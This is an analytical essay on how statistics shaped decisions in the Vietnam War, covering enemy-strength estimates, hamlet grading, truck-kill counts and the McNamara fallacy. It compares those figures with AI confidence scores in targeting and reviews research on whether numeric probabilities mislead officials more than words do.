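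MACV's commanders did not want to publish a much higher total. They proposed to drop the village militia from the estimate, since many of its members had no weapons and some were women, old men or boys. This was a reasonable argument about who counts as a soldier, but Adams reasonably replied that the militia's mines and booby traps killed and wounded many Americans.

The two sides negotiated through most of 1967, and the estimate went through 22 drafts. The final version put the number of soldiers, guerrillas and support troops at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organizers separately and left the militia out of the totals.

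Leaving the militia out of the official enemy force made the crossover arithmetic unsound, because dead militia members still went into the body count. Suppose the official force is 240,000 and gains 7,000 recruits in a month. American units report 9,000 enemy dead, but 4,000 of those were militia or civilians. On paper the force shrinks to 238,000, and MACV appears to have passed the crossover point. In fact the force has lost only 5,000 of the people MACV counts as soldiers, and has grown to 242,000. Both reports could be accurate by their own definitions, but subtracting one from the other would still give the wrong answer.

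MACV had a political reason for preferring a lower total. Johnson expected to run for reelection in 1968, and he had brought Westmoreland home to tell Congress and the public that the war was going well. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled that because the public figure was then 299,000, a total of 420,000 to 431,000 would lead reporters to a gloomy and mistaken conclusion, whatever caveats came with it. Abrams probably believed the conclusion would be mistaken, but he objected to how reporters would interpret the number as well as to the number itself.

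Richard Helms, the CIA's director, agreed to the lower total, and Adams called the agreement "a monument of deceit". Helms reasoned that the Army was doing the fighting and that Johnson already knew about the disagreement. He also wanted the military's cooperation in a separate dispute over the bombing of North Vietnam.

In January 1968 communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, and the CIA then adopted a much higher estimate, close to what Adams had recommended. Tet is weaker evidence for Adams's view than the captured documents are, though many people took it as proof that he had been right. About 80,000 people took part in the first attacks, which is consistent with either estimate, and most of the disagreement had been about part-time militia, who were not the main attackers.

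Guerrillas who farm by day are extremely hard to count, so some error was inevitable, and the two sides disagreed in good faith about whom to include. Incentives did the most harm because they helped decide which definition was adopted. Readers who saw only the total could no longer tell how much of the apparent decline came from the war and how much from the new definition.

### Grading hamlets

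The American effort combined attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers, with pacification, which meant bringing the rural population under the protection and administration of the South Vietnamese government. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) pairs the two policies with the reporting systems built to measure them. Estimates of enemy strength measured attrition, and the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) measured pacification.

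The Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV) launched the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) in January 1967, after a request from McNamara. Every month, the American adviser in each district filled out a worksheet on every hamlet there. He gave grades from A to E for three aspects of security, such as enemy attacks and political activity, and three of development, such as schools, clinics and public works. Hamlets under enemy control went into a separate category. A computer in Saigon compiled the results.

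A hamlet's grade was the average of its marks, with A worth 5 points and E worth 1. Officials called hamlets with an overall A, B or C "relatively secure" and divided the number of people living in them by the country's population. Using this method, they reported at the end of 1967 that about 67% of South Vietnamese were relatively secure.

Averaging the grades could hide poor security. If an adviser gave a hamlet D for all three aspects of security and B for all three aspects of development, the hamlet averaged (3 × 2 + 3 × 4) / 6 = 3, a C. Everyone in it then counted as relatively secure because its decent school and clinic had raised the average.

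The Army hired outside researchers to test the system. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed the advisers in 40 districts, about 18% of the districts that had an adviser. Vietnamese students separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers converted these interviews into grades, which they compared with the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

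| Grades compared with the advisers' | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Villagers, overall | 0.07 |
| Hamlet chiefs, overall | 0.35 |
| Researchers, overall | 0.23 |
| Hamlet chiefs, security only | 0.53 |
| Researchers, security only | 0.53 |
| Researchers, development only | 0.14 |

The advisers' overall grades were almost unrelated to those drawn from the villagers' answers. The two were within one letter of each other in 68.9% of hamlets, and Pool and colleagues calculated that unrelated grades would have come that close 66.8% of the time. When the gap was larger, the adviser's grade was nearly always the more optimistic one. It was more optimistic by more than one letter in 29.2% of all hamlets, and more pessimistic by that much in 1.9%.

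The researchers nevertheless called the system "basically sound", at least for following trends in security across a district or the whole country. They had some grounds for this. Villagers could comment on only 16 of the 35 topics on the worksheet, and the grades based on their answers were rough, which lowers the correlation. Agreement on security was still clearly better than chance. Even with a steady bias toward optimism, the system could show trends, although the 67% figure would be wrong.

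But the interviewers could not safely enter hamlets graded E or under enemy control, so nobody checked the grades in the most dangerous places. Pool and colleagues also said they had tested reliability, meaning agreement between observers, and not validity, meaning agreement with the truth. They had no independent record of the truth. An adviser and a hamlet chief could agree because both were right, or because the adviser got his information from the chief. Three-quarters of the advisers named the district chief, a South Vietnamese official, as a source, and 45% named village and hamlet chiefs.

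The advisers had a very difficult job. More than half had no training in Vietnamese. Of the six advisers with 80 or more hamlets to grade, only one visited at least 80% of them. Some misread the form, whose print was too small. A few gave hamlets an E for medical care because no American medical team had visited, even though a good government clinic was a short ride away. Advisers with language training broadly agreed with the researchers' grades in 14 of 16 districts, compared with 6 of 12 for those without it.

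Grades could also change when nothing had happened in the hamlet. Half of the advisers changed some of their predecessor's grades in their first month. When MACV revised the form in the spring of 1967, the share of advisers who changed grades jumped to between 68 and 91%, depending on the region. Pool and colleagues suggested that advisers put an asterisk beside a grade if their opinion had changed but the hamlet had not. Without the asterisk, an official in Saigon who saw a C become a B could not tell whether the hamlet had become safer or only the adviser's opinion had changed.

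Inflating numbers to win promotion badly damaged the body count, but it seems to have mattered less in the HES. All 40 advisers said they tried to report honestly, and only one admitted that his superior's likely reaction affected his grades. Two said their district chiefs had pressured them, without success. Officers might be reluctant to admit such things, even when promised anonymity. But the advisers were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic about security than the other sources, which is hard to explain if they were trying to look successful. The researchers warned that the incentive to inflate grades could grow as the HES became more prominent, since superiors knew little else about how an adviser was doing.

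In a revised system that MACV put into effect in 1970, advisers answered more factual questions and a computer worked out the grade. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* includes a program manual for a step called "Bayesian Score". The computer treated each answer as evidence for or against each possible grade. This made it harder for an adviser to aim for a particular grade, but the system could not correct a wrong answer, and somebody still had to judge how strongly each answer should count.

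The HES was controversial from the start, as Feichtinger (2022) notes in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, but scholars have found its data useful. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* uses the records to study the killing of civilians, and finds that it depended on how much control each side had over an area, as existing theories predicted. Random grades would be unlikely to produce that pattern, although errors in the same reports could have affected the measures of both control and violence.

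The main fault of the HES was measurement error, especially in single hamlets. The headline percentage also measured the wrong thing for many of its uses. Some advisers complained that the form mostly graded what the government was doing and gave little credit to private schools, churches and businesses. A village could have government troops and a government clinic and still feel no loyalty to the government. After the Tet Offensive, the relatively secure share fell from about 67% to about 60%. The drop reflected the attacks, but the earlier figures had not predicted them.

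### The sensor barrier

McNamara also backed an attempt to detect the enemy by machine. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon judged the bombing of North Vietnam a failure and proposed a barrier of mines, sensors and aircraft to stop troops and supplies on their way south. Planners estimated it would cost $1.5 billion to build and $740 million a year to run. Senior commanders doubted it was practical, but McNamara ordered work to begin before the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their final opinion.

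In 1968 the Pentagon gave up the fixed barrier along the border but continued the electronic part over the supply roads in Laos, under the name Igloo White. Aircraft dropped microphones and vibration detectors beside the roads, and other aircraft relayed their signals to a computer center in Thailand. Staff there estimated where a convoy was heading and sent planes to attack it. The aircrews then reported how many trucks they had destroyed, a count they usually made from the air, at night and over forest.

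In 1971 the staff of a Senate committee reported that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in the previous year than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance planes found few wrecks in the mornings, and airmen joked that a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" consumed the wrecks overnight.

Most of this was measurement error. Incentives probably made it worse, because truck kills were the program's main evidence of success. The sensors, the program's most advanced equipment, could detect a vehicle on a road fairly well but could not show whether a bomb had destroyed it, damaged it or missed. They therefore did little to check the kill count, which officials used to judge the program. The count was also a poor measure of whether the bombing achieved its purpose, which was to reduce the supplies reaching the South. North Vietnam could get more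 trucks from its allies, and its forces could keep fighting with the supplies that got through.

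## How far numbers were to blame for Vietnam

A count can be badly wrong without causing the decisions people blame on it, since leaders may disbelieve it or have other reasons for what they do. Many people still blame the Vietnam War on numbers. For example, the Kirkus review of *McNamara at War*, a 2025 biography, sums up the story as "the blind hubris of waging war by the numbers".

### The McNamara fallacy as an argument

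Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster, named the McNamara fallacy in a 1971 speech to marketing executives and described it in four steps. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought was fine as far as it went. Next, they disregard what they can't easily measure, or give it an arbitrary value. Then they presume it isn't very important, which he called "blindness". Finally, they say it doesn't exist, which he called "suicide". He also credited McNamara's methods with many strengths.

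The later steps are bad reasoning on any subject, because something's importance depends on people's goals, not on how easily their instruments can measure it. One story about McNamara fits the steps closely. Early in 1962 Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told him that McNamara's list of measures for the war left out how ordinary rural Vietnamese felt. McNamara wrote this down in pencil, then erased it and told Lansdale that it couldn't be measured.

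Blaming the fallacy for Vietnam, though, takes an argument with three premises:

1. American leaders relied on the numbers when they made their main decisions.
2. The numbers gave them false beliefs about the war.
3. Without the numbers, they would have chosen better.

The premises have to be true of the same people and the same decisions. If the body count misled a general in Saigon but the president escalated for other reasons, the count doesn't explain the escalation.

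### Whether leaders relied on the numbers

McNamara had good reasons to trust data. In Errol Morris's 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, he described his work as an analyst for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War. A fifth of the bombers sent to Germany were turning back before they reached their targets. The crews had to write down why, and McNamara's team concluded that the reasons were "baloney" and that the men were afraid. A commander then threatened to court-martial any crew that turned back, and the rate fell overnight. At Ford, research on car accidents led McNamara to introduce seat belts and padded instrument panels. So he knew what good data could do and that people with something to lose may fill in forms dishonestly.

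He was just as eager for data in Vietnam, although, according to *The War in Numbers*, the military would probably have relied on statistics almost as much without him. Its briefings stayed heavily statistical long after he left. Reliance on statistics extended far down the ranks. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved from places where they were more likely to find the enemy to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly.

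In *The Perfect War* (1986), the sociologist James William Gibson went further than other critics in blaming the numbers. He argued that officials ran the war like a factory, with officers as managers and enemy dead as the product, and that they gave little weight to what soldiers and villagers knew from experience.

In *No Sure Victory*, Daddis (2009) agrees that the Army's measurements of its progress did harm, but rejects the popular idea that it only counted bodies. MACV's monthly progress reports also covered air sorties, weapons losses, road security and hamlet defenses, among other things. McNamara had advised the command to measure everything it could. Daddis argues that its staff gathered far more data than they analyzed, and that officers couldn't say which measures were important because they had never agreed on a strategy. For example, a body count was useful when fighting North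 Vietnamese regiments in the mountains, but was little help in judging who controlled a village in the Mekong Delta.

The command tried to put politics into numbers, mostly badly, rather than treating it as unreal. Its failure was therefore closer to Yankelovich's second step than to his last two.

Enthoven and Smith, the former Systems Analysis officials, argued nearly the opposite, that the Pentagon hardly applied systems analysis to strategy in Vietnam and that the war suffered from too little analysis. Only one of the nine chapters in their book, *How much is enough?*, is about managing a war. Henry Kissinger, by contrast, thought the young analysts overreached when they started telling generals how to fight, according to The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022).

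Enthoven and Smith were defending their own office, but some evidence supports their account. The office's regular report on Southeast Asia carried a notice that it was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect McNamara's views. Their defense also covers only systems analysis, which compares options before leaders choose, whereas the body count and the hamlet grades tracked the results of a choice already made. The United States did a great deal of tracking in Vietnam and not much comparison, so leaders could have plenty of statistics without having used them to decide whether to fight a war of attrition.

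### Whether the numbers misled them

In the early 1960s McNamara believed the war was going well and pressed his subordinates for statistics that showed it. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics he trusted to argue that the war was going badly. *The War in Numbers* reports that he was furious and asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to make sure nothing like it happened again. By December he was admitting that the bureau had been right. His mistake in October is hard to blame on numbers as such, since he had rejected a correct reading of them.

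McNamara was deceived only briefly. Philip Taubman, who wrote a 2025 biography of McNamara with his brother William, says in Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara's double life* (2025) that McNamara pushed hard for escalation in mid-1965 but within months concluded that the United States could not win militarily. In December, President Johnson asked him whether this meant there was "no sure victory" whatever they did militarily. "That's right," McNamara answered. "We have been too optimistic."

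The evidence grows stronger over the next two years. Aurélie Basha i Novosejt's chapter *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* draws on a diary kept by John McNaughton, McNamara's closest adviser on Vietnam. In April 1966 McNamara told McNaughton that he wanted to order the troops out so badly he could hardly stand it. That spring a study McNamara had commissioned found, as the CIA had, that bombing had not appreciably reduced North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South. In October he returned from Vietnam and praised the war effort in public, but told Johnson in a private report that pacification had, if anything, "gone backward". In May 1967 he and McNaughton argued in a memo that the war was unwinnable.

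In public, McNamara sometimes used numbers to defend a policy he privately doubted. *The Fog of War* includes footage in which a reporter asks him whether the war has become a stalemate, and he replies that large military operations "have continued to show very substantial progress". Publishers Weekly's *McNamara at War*, another review of the biography, says that he cited misleading statistics in public after he had concluded that the war was unwinnable.

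McNamara's own later account is less clear. Morris asked him how his thinking had changed during the years of protest, and he answered, "I don't think my thinking was changing." He was in his eighties by then, and a diary written during those years is better evidence. Still, he didn't always turn his private despair into firm advice. In June 1966, for instance, he went along with the bombing of North Vietnam's oil depots after arguing for delay.

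The numbers probably misled other people much more. In the fall of 1966 American troops fought Operation Attleboro, a search for a Viet Cong division northwest of Saigon, and reported 1,016 enemy casualties. Major General William DePuy thought they had crippled the division. But Daddis found that the enemy had stopped fighting after the first week of November, withdrawn toward Cambodia, and returned when the Americans left.

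MACV made a more consequential error in counting North Vietnam's regular troops in the South, whom it could count much better than it could part-time militia. As the Tet Offensive began in January 1968, MACV put them at 55,744. By July it had raised its figure for that January to 93,501. *The War in Numbers* suggests that officials might have taken warnings of an attack more seriously if they had known about the buildup. This is perhaps the clearest case in which a wrong number left American leaders worse prepared. Even in this case, the error came partly from the command's wish for a low total.

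### Whether they would have chosen better without them

McNamara later called the war a mistake but still defended counting. *Excerpt from 'McNamara at War'* (Taubman and Taubman, 2025) quotes his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), where he wrote, "We were wrong, terribly wrong". In the memoir he also conceded that people can't quantify honor or beauty, but insisted that "things you can count, you ought to count", including deaths in a war of attrition.

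This defense is partly fair. Westmoreland chose attrition first, and the body count followed from that choice. But the reports then seemed to confirm that the strategy was working. Daddis argues that such measurements gave MACV a false sense of progress and so helped to keep poor methods in use. McNamara could have answered that people also neglect what nobody counts. In 1965 he had recommended sustained bombing with little concern for the people it would kill. Two years later he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to attach estimates of civilian and American casualties to their recommendations, so that officials would see the human cost.

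Several historians doubt that different numbers would have changed the main decisions. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), argued that presidents generally received realistic and often pessimistic advice but escalated anyway, because they thought losing South Vietnam would be intolerable and did what seemed necessary to prevent it. H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) blames Johnson for putting the 1964 election and his domestic program first, and the Joint Chiefs for failing to confront him, but it also faults McNamara's arrogance and his faith in quantitative analysis. Robert Komer, who had run the American pacification program, emphasized in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972) how American and South Vietnamese institutions constrained their own performance.

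McNamara's dealings with Johnson support the political explanation. Johnson asked him to delay requesting the full cost of the 1965 escalation from Congress, because he wanted to keep the budget low so that Congress would approve his social programs. McNamara agreed against his own judgment, and the two men hid a useful number. By 1967 Johnson was restoring bombing targets that McNamara had rejected. That November McNamara gave the president another memo, saying that their course was totally wrong. He told Morris that he never got a reply.

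McNamara came to think the deepest mistake was failing to understand the enemy. *Argument Without End* (1999), which he wrote with several scholars after meetings with former North Vietnamese officials, argued that both sides had misread each other and missed chances for peace. Americans had seen the war as part of the Cold War. In *The Fog of War*, McNamara describes a quarrel in Hanoi in 1995 with a former foreign minister, who told him that the Vietnamese had been fighting for independence and that no amount of bombing would have stopped them.

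The McNamara fallacy may partly explain why McNamara misunderstood what the North Vietnamese were fighting for, since motives are hard to measure. But Johnson and Rusk misunderstood it too, and they didn't need body counts to do so. Johnson, who was no statistician, warned in a 1966 speech that failing to meet aggression "means war, not peace", and Rusk saw the conflict in highly moral terms.

Leaders who ignored the statistics might not have listened to wiser people either. In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland asked for another 200,000 troops. One of the best arguments against sending them was Enthoven's finding that the enemy could limit its own losses, which came from counting who started firefights. Outside Vietnam, too, better numbers sometimes corrected bad ones. Time noted that the Army used to compare NATO with the Soviet bloc by counting divisions one for one, which ignored American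 advantages in firepower and support, until systems analysts made a more realistic comparison.

The third premise is much more plausible for the way Americans fought. Pressure for high body counts gave soldiers a reason to shoot people they might otherwise have spared. Some of those people would probably have lived if nobody had ranked battalions by kills. So a large share of the blame for how units behaved belongs to the numbers, but a much smaller share of the blame for the decision to escalate and continue the war.

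### What carries over to AI

*On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968), a conference paper from the middle of the war, warned that the "lessons" people drew from the war might be its worst disaster. One tempting lesson is that a military will repeat Vietnam if it relies on AI confidence scores.

Body counts and confidence scores both stand in for something that people can't observe directly, such as progress in a war or the use of a building. Both can look more exact than the evidence allows. MACV gave outdated estimates of enemy strength to the last digit, and the two decimal places in a score of 0.94 don't show that it was produced carefully either. Both depend on categories that somebody chose beforehand. MACV's rules counted a dead farmer of fighting age as an enemy, and a classifier trained on bad labels can classify a clinic as a military site. An officer could cite a high score to defend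 a strike he already wanted, much as McNamara cited statistics to defend a war he doubted.

The differences are at least as important:

| | Body count | Model score |
|---|---|---|
| When people see it | After the killing | Before a possible strike |
| Who or what produces it | Soldiers whose careers may depend on it | Software that has no career, though its makers and users have interests |
| How errors spread | They vary with the unit and the terrain | One fault can recur wherever the software runs |
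| Whether anyone can repeat the test | Rarely, once the bodies are gone | Yes, on the same data or on cases with known answers |

The body counts McNamara received came from people with an interest in the numbers, and nobody could rerun a firefight to see whether a company commander had told the truth. An AI model's confidence score is a prediction, so engineers can check it against known cases, change the program and test it again.

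That advantage lasts only as long as engineers can find out who or what the military actually hit, since tests can't fully stand in for a war. They may have to get this from the unit that carried out the strike, which brings back the problem of the body count. Suppose a system gives 100 people a 0.9 probability of being fighters, and the military kills them all. Only 60 were fighters, but 90 were men, and the unit reports every dead man as a fighter. The system will then appear perfectly calibrated, and engineers who retrain it on those reports will teach it to repeat the error.

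Leaders in Vietnam also had more to go on than a single number. McNamara could read CIA studies, visit the country and talk with McNaughton over many months, which is partly why the statistics didn't mislead him for long. An analyst with one minute per building may have little besides the score and the image it came from. It is therefore hard to argue that a number misled McNamara after 1965, but one could well mislead that analyst. Better information might be enough to make the analyst take a building off the list, but it would have done little for McNamara in 1967, when he already thought the war was unwinnable and lacked the power or the nerve to end it.

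## Whether numbers mislead decision-makers more than words do

Without a number, the analyst with one minute per building would usually get a phrase such as "probably military" instead. Critics of confidence numbers therefore have to show that numbers mislead people more than words do.

### The case against exact figures

The main worry about numbers is that people who see an exact figure will assume strong evidence lies behind it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) call this the "illusions-of-rigor" thesis in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Many intelligence officials believe it. A 2007 US estimate on Iraq avoided percentages because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

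The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgment, because they then need a procedure that seems to give the same answer whoever applies it. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which adopted stricter cost-benefit rules as railroads, utilities and rival agencies opposed its dams and waterways. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," Porter wrote. On this account, numbers gain authority by looking impersonal, whether or not they are accurate.

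Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people read precision as a sign of confidence. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found that people trust an estimate more when the speaker uses finer units, such as 365 days instead of a year, but not when they have reason to doubt the speaker. Trusting precision is sensible in conversation, because someone who says "63%" probably had a reason for not saying "60%", but software prints the extra digits whether or not there is a reason. These experiments compared exact figures with rounder ones, so they support rounding 0.94 to 0.9 more than they support replacing it with "very likely".

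In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) extends the worry to AI advice on whether to start a war. He argues that a percentage chance of success leaves out will and luck, and that leaders who rely on one may stop asking what kind of peace they want. He concedes that people without AI have a "dismal historical record" of predicting wars. In 2022, for example, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

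### "A fair chance"

Early in 1961 the CIA was training about a thousand Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether the plan could work. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* reproduces their answer of February 3. They thought the landing itself should succeed. But the exiles had no amphibious training, and only 18 of the brigade's 826 soldiers had logistics jobs. Without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Chiefs wrote, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

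*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently people understood that phrase. David Gray, the brigadier general who wrote the report, meant it as a warning and later said that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. McNamara also remembered reading it as a warning. But David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission", and supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefings. Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. Later that month Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, judged that the force had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro, according to a chronology by the A-Mark Foundation.

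In April the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, a different site from the one in the February plan, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Fifteen years later, Gray still regretted not insisting on a percentage.

A figure of 30% would have made it much harder for Kennedy to think that the Chiefs expected success. It might not have changed McNamara's advice, since he already thought the plan was unlikely to work but considered it the best opportunity the United States would get. The Chiefs would also have needed to explain what the figure assumed. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the "fair chance" depended on significant local support within two days. If the chance of that support was 20%, and the invasion had a 30% chance of success with it and none without it, the overall chance was 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The National Security Archive (2026) recounts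 that the CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had "no intelligence evidence" that Cubans would join in significant numbers.

### Kent's table of odds

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was "a serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

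Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of such phrases. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but decided that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. Their second table started from the numbers and had five levels:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
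| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

One of Kent's examples closely resembles the case of the analyst's building. An officer looks at aerial photographs and reports that an airfield is "almost certainly" military, by which he means about 90%. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". The table had flaws, such as having no phrase for a 15% chance.

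Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would ignore his definitions, which Kent admitted. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed usage and found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other phrases.

ODNI's seven bands of likelihood continue Kent's project. Better definitions help somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood likelihood phrases better when the definitions were based on evidence of how readers interpret them than when they came from the official American and British lists. But even a phrase everyone understands covers a range of chances, so it discards information.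 Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to categories like these made them less accurate.

### What officials did with numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the illusions-of-rigor thesis and related worries in two experiments. They recruited 407 national security officials from two American military colleges and 3,017 people online. About 62% of the officials were US officers at or around the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel.

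In the first experiment, 208 officials and 1,458 online respondents read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. The other 199 officials read only about the hostage rescue. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the chances in words or as percentages. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

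The table's middle columns show the two versions of one hostage scenario. The last column gives the usual readings of the phrases, taken from an earlier review by Mosteller and Youtz.

| Event | In words | As a percentage | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, soldiers rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| The enemy wounds or kills US soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
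| The raid wounds or kills civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |
| If the raid fails, the enemy kills the hostages | Almost certainly | 95% | 86% |

Among the 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Percentages lowered support for acting by an average of 0.45 points among the online respondents. Among the 208 officials the average drop was only 0.10, which could easily be chance, although their support for the raid in the table fell by 0.92. Friedman and colleagues found that people who saw percentages were generally more willing to wait for more information. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is therefore mixed, but the experiment did not support the fear that numbers make them bolder.

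The researchers don't know why percentages made people more cautious. Percentages may be easier to combine. The chance that the hostages are in the compound and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". The percentages may also have described a riskier raid than the words did. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 16% will worry less about civilians than one who sees 35%. The survey showed where each phrase stood on a seven-step scale, which may have reduced this difference. If the difference still explains part of the result, some of the officials who saw words supported the raid because, like Kennedy, they imagined better odds than the author meant.

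In the second experiment, estimates given in words were more accurate. The 208 officials and 1,561 online respondents estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. To compare them fairly, the researchers converted each phrase to a typical percentage and rounded the other group's percentages to the same values. Officials who gave percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the difference among online respondents was 11%.

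The people who gave percentages did worse because their answers were more extreme. The officials' percentages averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the phrases. Most of the gap in performance came from the weakest forecasters, and in the better half of each group the difference was not statistically significant. The menu of phrases may have helped the people who used it, because it had no option for complete certainty.

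Officials in a larger study were overconfident whether they used words or numbers. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed surveys of 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274, but answering 50% to every question would have scored a better 0.25.

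The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were judging was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 pairs of questions like this, the two average answers added up to 110% rather than 100%. An analyst may therefore be more likely to judge a building military when asked whether it is military than when asked whether it is civilian.

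These were quick answers to a survey, and analysts may do better in their ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts had been underconfident.

### The compound in Abbottabad

In April 2011 President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. In Friedman's account, the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said about 60%. Teams told to argue the skeptical side went as low as 30 or 40%, and other estimates reportedly clustered around 70 or 80%.

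Obama reportedly said the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he later complained that the percentages had "disguised uncertainty". KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) notes that he called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview, but in other accounts he concluded that it was 50-50. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

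Disagreement among advisers does not make something a coin flip. Nearly all the reported estimates were above 50%. Taking 95, 80, 70, 60 and 40 as a rough sample, the average is 69%. Under the Brier score, an average can never do worse than its members typically do:

score of the average = average of the scores − variance of the estimates

If bin Laden was in the compound, the five estimates had an average Brier score of 0.131 (lower is better), but a single estimate equal to their average would have scored 0.096. If he wasn't, the scores were 0.511 and 0.476. Obama could have gained this small advantage by averaging the estimates, without knowing which adviser was right.

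A simple average isn't always the best answer, though. Suppose two analysts start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone who has both pieces of evidence should be at about 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. If both analysts saw the same evidence, the estimate should stay at 70%. Obama's advisers seem to have disagreed mostly about how to interpret shared evidence, which favors something close to an average. He also had reason to give the lowest figures less weight, because people assigned to be skeptical may not have been reporting what they believed.

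In a 2015 article on these estimates, Friedman and Zeckhauser argued that a decision-maker can always reduce a range of probabilities to a single one. They recommended stating separately how much new information might change that probability. That statement would have helped Obama decide whether to wait, which an average alone could not do.

### One forecast and one outcome

Bin Laden's presence did not prove that 95% was a better estimate than 60%, because judging by that one outcome would rank a lucky claim of 100% above both. As Friedman points out, a general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and loses it may have judged badly or may have been unlucky. Finding out which requires checking the calibration of many such forecasts.

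According to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024), the Silicon Valley company Rhombus Power used generative AI to forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine about four months ahead, with a stated certainty of 80%. The invasion happened, but one correct forecast is weak evidence that the company's 80% forecasts are reliable.

Suppose it is equally plausible that the company's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time or only half the time. One success favors the first possibility by 0.8 to 0.5, which raises its probability from 50% to about 62%. If Russia had not invaded, the probability would have fallen to about 29%, so one failure would also have been inconclusive. A record of 16 successes in 20 independent forecasts would favor the first possibility by about 47 to one.

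Even that calculation is valid only if it includes every forecast. A company has good reason to publicize its successes, and the same report mentions no failures. If Rhombus had also given 80% to several invasions that never happened, the forecast about Ukraine would look much less impressive. To judge the system, a government would need a dated record of every forecast, made before the outcome was known.

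### From human estimates to machine estimates

The experiments with officials make it hard to argue that vague words are safer than numbers. Seeing numbers did not make people more eager to act, and those who used words were still badly overconfident. The weakness the experiments found was in how people produced numbers, and even brief training reduced it.

But the scenarios in the 2017 experiment differed from a targeting screen in ways that probably encouraged caution. The percentages were round and came from human analysts, who stressed that their judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information. Respondents also saw several risks, including the risk to civilians. The analyst in the invented case sees only one score, with two decimal places and no warning.

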